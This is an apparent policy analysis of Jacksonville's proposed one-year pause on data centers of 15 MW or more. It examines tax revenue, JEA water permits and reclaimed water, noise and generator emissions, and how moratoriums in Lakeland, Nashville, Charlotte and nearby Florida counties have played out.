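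A data center could replace only a small part of the $180 million loss. The $11 million in the earlier illustration is about 6 percent of it. Replacing all of it would take more than $16 billion in new taxable property. The amendment also limits what the city may spend property tax on, though those limits should not apply to JEA's payment or the tax on electricity.

The property tax revenue would also come too late to help with the 2027 and 2028 shortfalls. Florida assesses property each January 1 and generally doesn't tax a new building until it is substantially complete. A data center approved in 2027 that took two years to build would pay little property tax before late 2030. A one-year pause would therefore barely affect those shortfalls, although it could delay later revenue by up to a year.

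## Water, noise and backup generators

Peluso says Jacksonville has "a ton of water underneath us" and imagines this makes it a natural place to build a data center, according to WOKV. There is a lot of water, but the state limits how much anyone may pump, and JEA already uses about 90 percent of its allowance. A developer can also choose a cooling system that uses almost no water, so an ample supply is less of an attraction than he suggests.

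Water has been more of an obstacle elsewhere in Florida. In July, Palm Beach County commissioners voted 5–1 to halt a proposed AI data center called Project Tango. In *Water supply concerns remain top hindrance for AI data centers* (Brutus, 2026), a Florida Atlantic University expert called water supply the main hindrance to such projects.

### How data centers use water

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. In an evaporative system, water carries the heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. Evaporating about 1.5 liters removes one kilowatt-hour of heat. The operator must also drain and replace some of the remaining water, because minerals build up in it.

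In a closed-loop system, the same liquid circulates between the servers and outdoor coolers, where fans blow air over it. The operator fills the loop once and tops it up occasionally. The term can mislead because some data centers have a closed loop inside the building and an evaporative tower outside. A city that wants to save water would do better to limit how many gallons a data center uses than to require a "closed loop".

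Air cooling, the oldest method, blows chilled or outside air through the server rooms. It needs little or no water, but tightly packed AI servers are hard to cool this way, and outside air provides little cooling in a Jacksonville summer.

In a 2016 report, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used a rate of 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, about what a cooling tower needs for evaporation and draining. Their 2024 report put the US average for 2023 at about 0.36 liters, which is lower because many data centers evaporate little or no water. The table applies these rates to a 100 MW site running at full power and compares the results with the 129 million gallons a day (mgd) that JEA supplied on average in the year to September 2025, according to JEA's *Annual Disclosure Report Water and Sewer and District Energy System*.

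| Cooling at a 100 MW site | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Gallons per day | Share of JEA's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 1.8 | 1,140,000 | 0.9% |
| US average, 2023 | 0.36 | 228,000 | 0.2% |
| Closed loop with dry coolers | Close to 0 | A few thousand, mostly for staff | Under 0.01% |

The first two results are slightly high because the rates apply only to the computers' electricity use, not the whole site's. Even so, an evaporative 100 MW site would be JEA's third-largest water customer, just behind the City of Jacksonville. A 500 MW site would use about 5.7 million gallons a day, close to the figure of up to 5 million for some hyperscale sites in WUSF's *Proposals for massive data centers are popping up across Florida* (2026).

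Saving water usually takes more electricity, especially on hot afternoons, when JEA's summer demand is close to its peak. JEA's prices may give developers a reason to use water instead. At the commercial rate JEA charged from October 2025, the evaporative site's water would cost about $1.3 million a year, plus sewer charges on the water it drained. If dry cooling raised the site's electricity use by 5 percent, the extra power would cost about $2 million, not counting fuel.

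Power plants use water too, so a data center with dry coolers may still add to water use elsewhere. Six hyperscale sites planned along the Georgia–South Carolina border would get their electricity from plants that draw on the Savannah River, according to *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026).

### The aquifer and JEA's pumping limit

JEA's drinking water comes from the Floridan aquifer, a body of water-bearing limestone under most of Florida and parts of Georgia and South Carolina. JEA calls it one of the most productive aquifers in the world. But heavy pumping lowers the pressure in the aquifer, which can reduce the flow of springs and draw salty water upward. Salt water is already rising into some of JEA's wells from deep cracks in the rock.

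The St. Johns River Water Management District, a state agency, uses consumptive use permits to decide who may pump water and how much. Its *2023 North Florida Regional Water Supply Plan* projects that the region's use of fresh groundwater will rise from 461 million gallons per day in 2015 to 596 million in 2045. The plan concludes that groundwater alone can't meet that growth without unacceptable harm, and that pumping in its present locations already exceeds what the aquifer can sustain.

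JEA's permit allows it to pump an average of 142.26 million gallons per day (mgd) through 2031. It pumped 127.9 mgd in 2024, which left about 14 mgd unused. A 100 MW data center with evaporative cooling would use about 8 percent of that unused amount, and a 500 MW one would use about 40 percent.

The unused amount is shrinking as the region grows. The average amount of water JEA supplies rose by 5 mgd between 2022 and 2025. If it keeps rising at that pace, JEA will have only about 3 mgd to spare by 2031, too little for a 500 MW site with evaporative cooling. The permit expires on May 10, 2031, according to the St. Johns River Water Management District's *Consumptive Use Technical Staff Report* (2018). JEA will therefore need a new water permit at about the time its gas plant gives it enough electricity for a hyperscale data center.

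The permit also requires the district to revoke all or part of it if JEA's pumping damages wetlands or springs or draws in significant salt water, unless JEA carries out an approved plan to correct the problem.

New state minimum flows for two rivers well west of Jacksonville, the Lower Santa Fe and the Ichetucknee, took effect on July 1, 2026, adding another constraint. Flow in the Ichetucknee and its springs has fallen by roughly 10 to 20 percent over more than 90 years, according to the Florida Senate's *Ratification of Rules of the Department of Environmental Protection* (2026). Under the Florida Department of Environmental Protection's *Offset Requirements*, a new permit holder whose pumping could reduce either river's flow must generally offset the effect before pumping starts or join a regional project that does so.

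Existing permit holders such as JEA have more time. If their permits allow more pumping than they needed in 2025, and the extra pumping could affect the rivers, they have five years to identify an offsetting project and up to 20 years to complete it. A data center that drilled its own wells could therefore face a stricter timetable than one that bought water from JEA.

The St. Johns River Water Management District already applies such conditions to utilities. Its *Governing Board Full Agenda* (2026) included a permit for St. Johns County's utility to pump 21.58 million gallons a day through 2046, or up to 27.11 million if it met the offset requirements.

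### Reclaimed water

Data centers can use reclaimed water, which is wastewater treated for reuse, instead of drinking water for cooling. Amazon plans to use more than 83 million gallons of it a year at a Mississippi data center starting in 2027, according to WaterWorld's *Veolia, Amazon partner to advance water reuse at Mississippi data center* (2026). That is about 227,000 gallons a day.

JEA has far more than that. Its plants treated about 84 million gallons of wastewater a day in the year to September 2025 and could produce 47 million gallons of reclaimed water a day, but JEA sold only about 17 million. Most of its treated wastewater still goes into rivers and other surface waters. A 2021 state law requires utilities to end most such discharges by 2032, so JEA has good reason to look for large customers for reclaimed water.

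However, another project may need much of this water. JEA and the region's water agencies plan to send 40 mgd from the Buckman and Southwest wastewater plants through treatment wetlands and into the aquifer. Construction would cost an estimated $1.1 billion, according to St. Johns River Water Management District and Suwannee River Water Management District's *2023 North Florida Regional Water Supply Plan First Addendum* (2025). The two plants together treated an average of about 37 mgd last year, so the project could use everything they produce now. The research phase could take up to 10 years, according to News4JAX's *Jacksonville wastewater plan could reshape North Florida water supply* (2026).

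The Arlington East plant may be a better source for a data center. JEA plans to raise its reclaimed water capacity from 8 million to 25 million gallons per day by 2029. A developer would still need a pipeline to the site.

### SB 484's water rules

Florida's SB 484 bars water districts from issuing a consumptive use permit to a data center of 50 MW or more if the proposed use would harm the area's water resources or if local zoning and the comprehensive plan prohibit it. A district must issue the permit if the applicant shows that the use is reasonable and beneficial, won't interfere with existing legal uses and is consistent with the public interest.

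Florida Administrative Code's *Conditions for Issuance of Permits* applied that three-part test to everyone seeking a permit from the St. Johns district before the new law. The new law mainly adds procedural requirements. A large data center can't get a permit without a hearing, and if it asks for 100,000 gallons a day or more, it must list every use and loss of water and submit a conservation plan that includes recycling its cooling water.

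The district must also require reclaimed water in place of some or all of the groundwater or surface water when all of these conditions hold:

- a suitable supply is available and permitted;
- pipes with enough capacity and quality reach the property boundary;
- the applicant is able to connect to them;
- using the water is environmentally, economically and technically feasible;
- its use would not conflict with the applicant's discharge permit, if it has one.

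The Florida Senate's *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026) says districts may do this, but the law uses "shall". The second condition is the weakest, because a developer could avoid the requirement by choosing land that no reclaimed water pipe reaches. Jacksonville could prevent this by allowing large data centers with evaporative cooling only where such a pipe exists. The city's rule would also bind the district, because the district can't permit a water use that local zoning and the comprehensive plan prohibit.

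### Buying water from JEA

A data center that buys all its water from JEA probably doesn't need its own consumptive use permit. These permits cover withdrawals, which JEA makes under a public supply permit. JEA already supplies hospitals and a large bottling company this way.

If so, SB 484's water rules would not apply to such a data center, because they take effect only when one applies for a permit. No hearing would be mandatory, and the state would not require the data center to use reclaimed water. As with the law's electricity rates, residents would depend mostly on JEA. The district could still enforce JEA's overall limit, but that limit doesn't restrict how much water JEA sells to any one customer.

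JEA's policy is to supply water to anyone in its urban and suburban service area who asks for it. Its board could set conditions for large cooling loads, such as a daily maximum or a requirement to use reclaimed water. The council could ask for these conditions without waiting for the moratorium to pass.

### Noise from fans and generators

Christina Reichert, an attorney at the environmental group Earthjustice, told WUSF that hyperscale data centers are "very, very loud" and that their low-frequency noise can affect health. Todd Furniss, a technology executive, also expected noise "if left unabated", according to FOX 13's *Florida data center freeze*. Neither gave a measurement, and the noise neighbors hear depends on the equipment, the distance and any barriers in between.

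Cooling fans run day and night. Dry coolers generally need more fans than evaporative systems, so a design that saves water can make more noise. Generators are louder but run much less often. Manufacturers commonly rate a large diesel generator in a sound-reducing enclosure at about 75 decibels, measured 23 feet away.

Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so one such generator would be at about 50 decibels 400 feet away, roughly the level of a quiet office. A 100 MW site might have 40 of them. If all 40 ran at once, the level would be about 66 decibels at 400 feet, louder than normal conversation, and about 54 decibels at 1,600 feet. This estimate ignores walls and treats the generators as standing in one place, but it shows how setbacks and testing one generator at a time both reduce noise.

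Most noise codes use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it less well. A deep hum can therefore stay within the limit and still keep people awake. A separate limit on low-pitched sound would address this.

In its 2024 report, Virginia's audit commission also found that data center noise was a problem mainly for nearby residents and was usually too quiet to damage hearing. These findings support rules about where data centers can be built more than keeping them out of a whole city. Chandler, Arizona, requires sound studies for new data centers and limits routine generator testing to daytime hours on weekdays.

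Jacksonville's Environmental Protection Board has already set noise limits for the city. The council would need to find out whether those limits cover low-frequency hum and whether they exempt generator tests, as many cities' rules do.

### Generator exhaust

Diesel exhaust contains fine soot and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Federal standards let large emergency generators emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel vapors per kilowatt-hour. At that limit, 100 MW of generators running at full power would emit about 640 kilograms an hour, or nearly 8 metric tons a year if all were tested for an hour a month. Generators that meet the stricter federal standard for non-emergency use emit about a tenth as much nitrogen oxide.

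The Virginia commission found that data centers in Northern Virginia emitted about 7 percent of what their permits allowed and accounted for less than 4 percent of the region's nitrogen oxide emissions. But Jacksonville is more exposed to hurricanes. If a storm cut power to a 100 MW site, its generators could emit about 15 metric tons of nitrogen oxides a day.

Federal rules limit each emergency generator to 100 hours of testing and maintenance a year but don't limit how long it can run during a real outage. A site with this many generators would probably also need a state air permit limiting its total emissions. A developer who accepted interruptible service from JEA could face stricter rules, because running generators during a planned interruption generally doesn't count as emergency use.

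### Where state permits stop

State permits cover the total amount of pumping and exhaust fairly well, but they do little about conditions next to a particular site.

| Harm | Existing controls | What would take a city or JEA rule |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater use | District permits for JEA and for private wells | A limit on JEA water for one site; reclaimed water for JEA customers |
| Fan and generator noise | The city's general noise limits; no state permit | Setbacks, sound studies and low-frequency limits |
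| Generator exhaust | Federal engine standards and state air permits | Distance from homes; time of day for tests |

The moratorium would not add any of the rules in the last column. SB 180's freeze could also block new setbacks or noise standards for data centers until October 2027. JEA's terms for selling water are less clearly land development regulations, so its board might be able to act sooner, though the Palm Coast ruling makes that uncertain.

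## What one-year pauses have produced elsewhere

A moratorium stops applications, but local officials still have to write the rules that follow it. The pauses around Jacksonville are all less than six months old, and none appears to have led to permanent rules yet. There is more evidence from Nashville, where the pause ended on December 1, and Charlotte, where the council has extended a 150-day pause to more than 16 months.

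### Northeast Florida

The table compares four pauses in the region with the Jacksonville bill.

| County | Adopted | Length | Size threshold | Pending projects | Work so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nassau | June 2026 | Up to 12 months | None | None as of April | Public workshops planned |
| Clay | June 23, 2026 | Up to 12 months | None | Not reported | None reported |
| St. Johns | November 3, 2026 | To October 31, 2027 | "Medium- and large-scale"; no MW figure reported | None | Study just beginning |
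| Flagler | By November 2026 | One year, as proposed | Not reported | None as of June | Help available from the regional council |
| Jacksonville (bill) | Not adopted | One year | 15 MW | None reported | None |

St. Johns County will use its pause to study how data centers could affect its utilities and infrastructure, Hertz reported. The pause took effect on November 13, according to WOKV, so staff have slightly less than a year. Hertz also lists Flagler among the counties that have passed a pause. In June, Flagler expected to take up its ordinance in July, according to FlaglerLive.

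The pauses in Nassau and Clay set no minimum size for data centers, according to Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026), which compares pauses in ten Florida counties. The draft that Nassau debated in May also covered permits to expand or operate a data center, according to News4JAX's *Pass the moratorium* (2026). Nassau planned workshops where experts would explain the effects on the environment, water and the power grid, Jacksonville Today (2026) reported. At Clay's hearing, a resident hoped the county would ban data centers entirely, but commissioners questioned whether a ban would be legal, according to Action News Jax's *Clay County Commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers*. Both pauses are nearly half over, with no sign of draft rules.

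Nassau's and Clay's pauses end by June 2027, about three months before SB 180's freeze on stricter local rules expires. Both counties may have to choose between adopting legally doubtful rules, extending their pauses, and letting the pauses end with the old code still in place. St. Johns will have 30 days after the freeze ends before its pause expires.

A Jacksonville pause from January 2027 to January 2028 would outlast all three. Taylor, the St. Johns commissioner, worried that projects would go to whichever county stayed open. If Nassau and Clay reopened on schedule, developers that Jacksonville turned away could apply there during roughly the last six months of the city's pause.

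### Lakeland's pause

Lakeland is the closest parallel to Jacksonville because it owns its electric utility, Lakeland Electric. The debate there began with Project Swan, a proposal for a 600,000-square-foot data center a few miles west of downtown. Direct Message News' *Lakeland, Florida just paused a 600,000-square-foot, 100-megawatt data center* (2026) puts the project's demand at 100 MW, a figure that local television reports don't include. That demand would be at the bottom of JEA's range for a hyperscale site.

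Lakeland's city commission passed a one-year moratorium 4–3 on August 3. It covers new data centers and other large electricity users with a projected peak demand of 50 MW or more, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Lakeland officials pass 1-year data center moratorium*. Tampa Bay 28's *Lakeland begins drafting one-year moratorium for large-scale data centers* reports that the city attorney took the definition of a large load customer from SB 484.

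The three commissioners who voted no thought the wording was too broad and would be unfair to smaller data centers that wanted to expand. Lakeland's draft named data centers and large load customers separately, so the 50 MW threshold may have applied only to the large load customers, and the draft may have covered data centers of any size. If the threshold applied to data centers too, the objection makes little sense. An exemption for small sites, such as those of 25 MW or less, would have answered the objection.

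Jacksonville's 15 MW threshold works as an exemption of this kind, though it may be too low. If most of the growth JEA expects from its existing data centers is at one site, that site would end up above 15 MW but probably below 25 MW.

Lakeland's pause also covers factories and other large users that the Jacksonville bill leaves out. At the first reading, Commissioner Ashley Troutman called it shortsighted to define the problem by the term "data center" alone, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Lakeland takes next step to 1-year moratorium on data center developments*. Troutman has a point for a utility short of capacity, because a 60 MW factory would need about as much new capacity from JEA as a 60 MW data center.

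Including large load customers could also extend the pause beyond Lakeland's city limits. Lakeland Electric serves customers outside the city. Lakeland has no say over zoning there, but it might be able to delay an agreement to supply power to a building the county approves. Jacksonville would find this harder because JEA's own board makes such decisions. The council would need the board to adopt a matching pause on large requests for service.

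Scott Bishop of Lakeland Electric, the city's utility, told Lakeland's commissioners at the first reading that he liked the moratorium because large loads seemed to threaten reliable and affordable power. A similar statement from JEA, Jacksonville's utility, would help Peluso and Holder.

It is unclear whether the pause applies to Project Swan. Tampa Bay 28 described the project in June as separate from the moratorium, but a Direct Message News headline says the city is pausing it. The city had no other formal requests for large data centers in June, according to FOX 13's *Lakeland moves forward with drafting 12-month moratorium on large-scale data centers*. If Project Swan is exempt, the pause may not be delaying any project.

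Before the vote, Commissioner Chad McLeod asked how a moratorium would improve the city's ability to gather information. Lakeland could have studied data centers while still taking applications. Another commissioner, Mike Musick, warned that the city had a lot to do within the year "to even make it worthwhile". Four months later, Lakeland does not seem to have released any findings or draft rules.

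### How 15 MW compares

Jacksonville's threshold is between the lowest and highest in Palm Beach County's comparison of counties. Pasco County's is 2.5 MW, Bay County's is 5 MW, and Holmes, Leon and Walton counties use 50 MW. The other five counties have no threshold.

Savannah, Georgia, has drafted a pause that would apply to data centers of 10 MW or more. The draft would also prohibit converting warehouses and industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more into data centers. Jacksonville is also a port city with many large warehouses, but the reported terms of its bill don't mention conversions.

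### Rules written without a pause

Hillsborough County has made more visible progress than most places with a moratorium. On August 5 its commissioners told staff to evaluate possible rules, and by November staff had outlined them, according to Tampa Bay 28. The options include:

- requiring planned-development zoning, or allowing data centers only as conditional uses in certain districts;
- minimum distances to protect residents, livestock and sensitive wildlife from noise;
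- more screening around sites, and designs that break up large blank walls;
- limits on cooling with drinking water, and a requirement to use reclaimed water.

These are options in a staff report, and the commission hasn't adopted any of them. Hillsborough also had less need for a pause, because a data center there already needs a rezoning that commissioners can refuse. Alachua County is in a similar position. Its code allows uses that resemble the listed ones, but the county says large data centers don't qualify because of their size, operating hours, traffic and demands on public services. Jacksonville would have the same protection only if its code can be read the same way.

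By contrast, the moratorium that Tampa's city council advanced in November would give staff time to review the city's plans and codes. Tampa could borrow much of what Hillsborough's staff have already written, which might shorten the pause or make it unnecessary.

Davidson County, North Carolina, adopted rules without a pause. Commissioners asked for a study over the summer, and staff spent months working on rules for noise, water, power use and environmental effects. On October 26 the board rejected a moratorium and voted 5–2 for the rules, according to WHQR's *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium* (2026). Some residents still wanted a pause because they thought the county needed to do more on wildlife.

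No developer had submitted a proposal in Davidson County by then, so the county was not harmed by the lack of a pause. Jacksonville would be taking a bigger risk without one, because JEA has already received 50 or more requests. Still, the example suggests that a government can write basic standards without halting applications for a full year.

### Nashville's rules and the project next to the zoo

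Nashville, like Jacksonville, has a merged city and county government. Its council approved its first data center rules and a pause on new permits at the same meeting on July 21, according to Nashville Scene's *The Metro Council*. WPLN's *Nashville passes first regulations on data centers* reports that both measures passed less than two months after they were proposed. The main rules were therefore written before the pause began, and the pause gave the city a little over four months to look for gaps in them, although some reports call it a six-month pause.

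The rules divide data centers into five classes by size and electrical load, and prohibit the largest class throughout the county. According to NewsChannel 5's *New strict data center rules in Nashville*, small data centers must be at least 100 feet from homes, schools, parks, zoos and other sensitive places. Medium ones generally need 500 feet and large ones half a mile. All must use closed-loop cooling, monitor noise around the clock and stay within 65 decibels at the property line by day and 55 at night. The utilities must also confirm they have the capacity to serve the site. Jacksonville could easily copy this last rule, which would involve JEA early in each decision.

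A city report released after the rules passed found the half-mile distance unusually strict but the shorter ones typical. It identified 13 subjects for further work, including vibration, increases in background noise and contaminants in cooling wastewater. On December 1, as the pause expired, the council gave the first of three required approvals to a bill on what happens to data centers after they close. Community groups wanted the city to extend the pause until it had dealt with the other gaps, NewsChannel 5 reported.

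The rules may have come too late for the project that prompted them, which DC BLOX, an Atlanta developer, plans to build next to the Nashville Zoo. In July the mayor warned in *Mayor Freddie O'Connell's Message to Metro Council Regarding Tuesday’s Data Center Legislation* (O'Connell, 2026) that the legislation might not arrive in time to apply to the site. He also pointed out that the old code didn't distinguish between a server room and a 100 MW campus.

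DC BLOX filed for permits before the rules passed. The zoning administrator, Joel Hargis, first classified the project as an office and then as a warehouse, both of which the old zoning allowed there. Hargis concluded that Tennessee law required the city to apply the rules in force when the company filed, according to *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026), from the local news site Focal News.

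On December 3, Nashville's Board of Zoning Appeals ruled that DC BLOX could not proceed under the old rules, according to *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center* (Montesinos, 2026). The dispute may continue because the company is appealing a federal judge's dismissal of its lawsuit against the city.

Nashville could also stop the project by acquiring the land, but that could be expensive. The council voted 27–5 to let the city buy or condemn it, according to TechRadar's *Nashville will use 'eminent domain' to block a $700 million data center*. DC BLOX paid $23 million for the land in July, and the county had assessed it at about $37 million the year before. Supporters of the Jacksonville bill can reasonably cite this potential expense as the cost of waiting until a developer has chosen a site.

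But the bill's 15 MW threshold would have only partly helped Nashville. DC BLOX originally planned a 10 MW building and a 40 MW building, then removed the larger one from its website, according to Scarano's *DC Blox still 'working through the size and scope of the project'*. The threshold would have covered the 40 MW building but not the 10 MW one on its own. The zoo also objected to the smaller building, and its board unanimously rejected a deal that would have allowed only that one, according to NewsChannel 5's *Data center rules, rejected MOU*.

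### Charlotte's extension

Charlotte's moratorium began on June 8 and was due to end on November 5. The city planned to spend the first 75 days on research and the other 75 on proposing and adopting any changes to its code, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, helped the city report on the effects of data centers. A task force began work on recommendations, and the city held six public sessions.

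Charlotte's initial data center moratorium produced no new rules. In September, staff wanted up to nine more months to work on air pollution monitoring and noise limits, according to WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* (2026). On October 26, the council unanimously extended the moratorium to October 18, 2027, making it more than three times as long as planned.

State law was part of the reason, because North Carolina prohibits local governments from making a property's existing zoning more restrictive. Council member Kimberly Owens called this the only obstacle to "some smart regulatory steps", according to WHQR's *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (2026). The city hopes the legislature will change the law in 2027.

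SB 180 puts Jacksonville in much the same position, except that Florida's statewide freeze ends in October 2027. Without a plan for the months before then, Jacksonville could finish its research and then have to wait, as Charlotte is doing.

According to WHQR's *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* (2026), Charlotte's pause also did not stop the largest projects, two data centers that already had approval. It stopped permits for a much smaller American Towers expansion near homes and a nature preserve. Many union members wanted the pause to end. Melissa Reyes, an electrician and organizer, said her union represented 1,000 people who work on data centers in the area. She said she had seen 100 construction workers at a data center that was already operating, because of constant upgrades. This suggests that counts of permanent staff may understate the work a data center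 provides.

Other places have extended their pauses too. Marietta, Georgia, replaced a six-month pause with one that runs through 2027, partly to evaluate the limits of its utilities, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Marietta extends data center moratorium through 2027*. Lexington, Kentucky, extended its pause to October 2027 while advancing a zoning change, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026). In Florida, Lake County's commissioners extended theirs through June 2027 to get more time to write rules, according to WFTV's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026). Jacksonville's council should therefore expect pressure for a second year, when property rights claims would pose a greater legal risk.

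### Whether projects have moved next door

There is no documented case of a data center project moving to a neighboring place because of a pause, though people on both sides have predicted it. In Citrus County, north of Tampa, a critic named Pellegrino said that under a moratorium the county would lose jobs and investment that its neighbors were trying to attract, according to The Floridian's *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons*. The article does not quote Pellegrino identifying a project that had left.

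The nearest thing to evidence comes from Pasco County. Commissioner Lisa Yeager said an agent had pestered a local landowner and offered ten times her asking price, FOX 13 reported. Neighboring Citrus and Hernando counties already had pauses when Pasco adopted its own, so the agent might have been looking for land in a county without one, but might equally have been making offers across the region. Yeager didn't connect the offer to the neighbors' pauses.

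Fort Meade, in the same county as Lakeland, approved a data center before Lakeland's commission voted for a moratorium, so it is not another example. In Nashville, DC BLOX responded to new restrictions by shrinking its plans and going to court rather than leaving.

Pauses could still have such an effect despite the lack of evidence. Most are too recent to judge, and developers often look for land through agents without revealing their names. A better test would compare inquiries over a year or two in places with and without a pause. JEA could help by reporting how many requests it receives each quarter and where the sites are, including those in the parts of Clay and St. Johns counties that it serves.

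There is also little evidence on whether moratoriums kill economic development, as Palm Coast council member Gambaro claims. In one of the few official estimates, Palm Beach County staff expected a one-year pause on data centers of 50 MW or more to prevent about two businesses from applying. They did not estimate how many of those would have gained approval or gone elsewhere.

### Deadlines and drafts

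The governments that accomplished the most wrote their rules early. Nashville had a complete set before its pause began. Dickson County, Tennessee, introduced draft rules in November, two months before its pause ends, according to Scarano's *Dickson County considers strict new data center zoning rules*. The draft would create a special industrial district with a minimum lot of 25 acres, plus 5 acres for every 10,000 square feet of data center. A building the size of Project Swan would need about 325 acres, so the rules could exclude most large projects without explicitly banning them.

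Some pauses lead toward an outright ban. Walton County, in the Florida Panhandle, adopted a one-year pause and has also drafted an ordinance that would permanently prohibit data centers and large load customers, with no variances. Such a ban requires much less research than rules that permit some data centers under set conditions.

Clay County's ordinance (2026) directs staff to consult electric utilities, study zoning and environmental effects, review other governments' rules, and then recommend regulations to the commission. The pause ends after 12 months or when new rules take effect, whichever comes first. The provision on recommendations sets no deadline, so staff could deliver them in the last month.

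A proposal published by Putnam County (2026) deals with this problem. It would create a study committee, including residents and a business representative, that must report at least 60 days before the pause expires. It would also bar the county from signing nondisclosure agreements, making it easier for the committee to learn what developers are planning.

Even a good study may not settle how a particular project would work. Suncoast Searchlight's *After public outcry, DeSoto County moves forward on data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the chief executive of the company planning a data center complex there said the complex might use no water or as much as 3 million gallons a day. Permanent rules therefore need to require firm figures from each applicant, as Dickson County's draft does for noise by requiring a study.

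In Jacksonville, 60 days would probably be too short for a zoning bill's reviews and hearings. The council could instead amend the moratorium bill to require recommendations by October 1, 2027, when SB 180's freeze ends.
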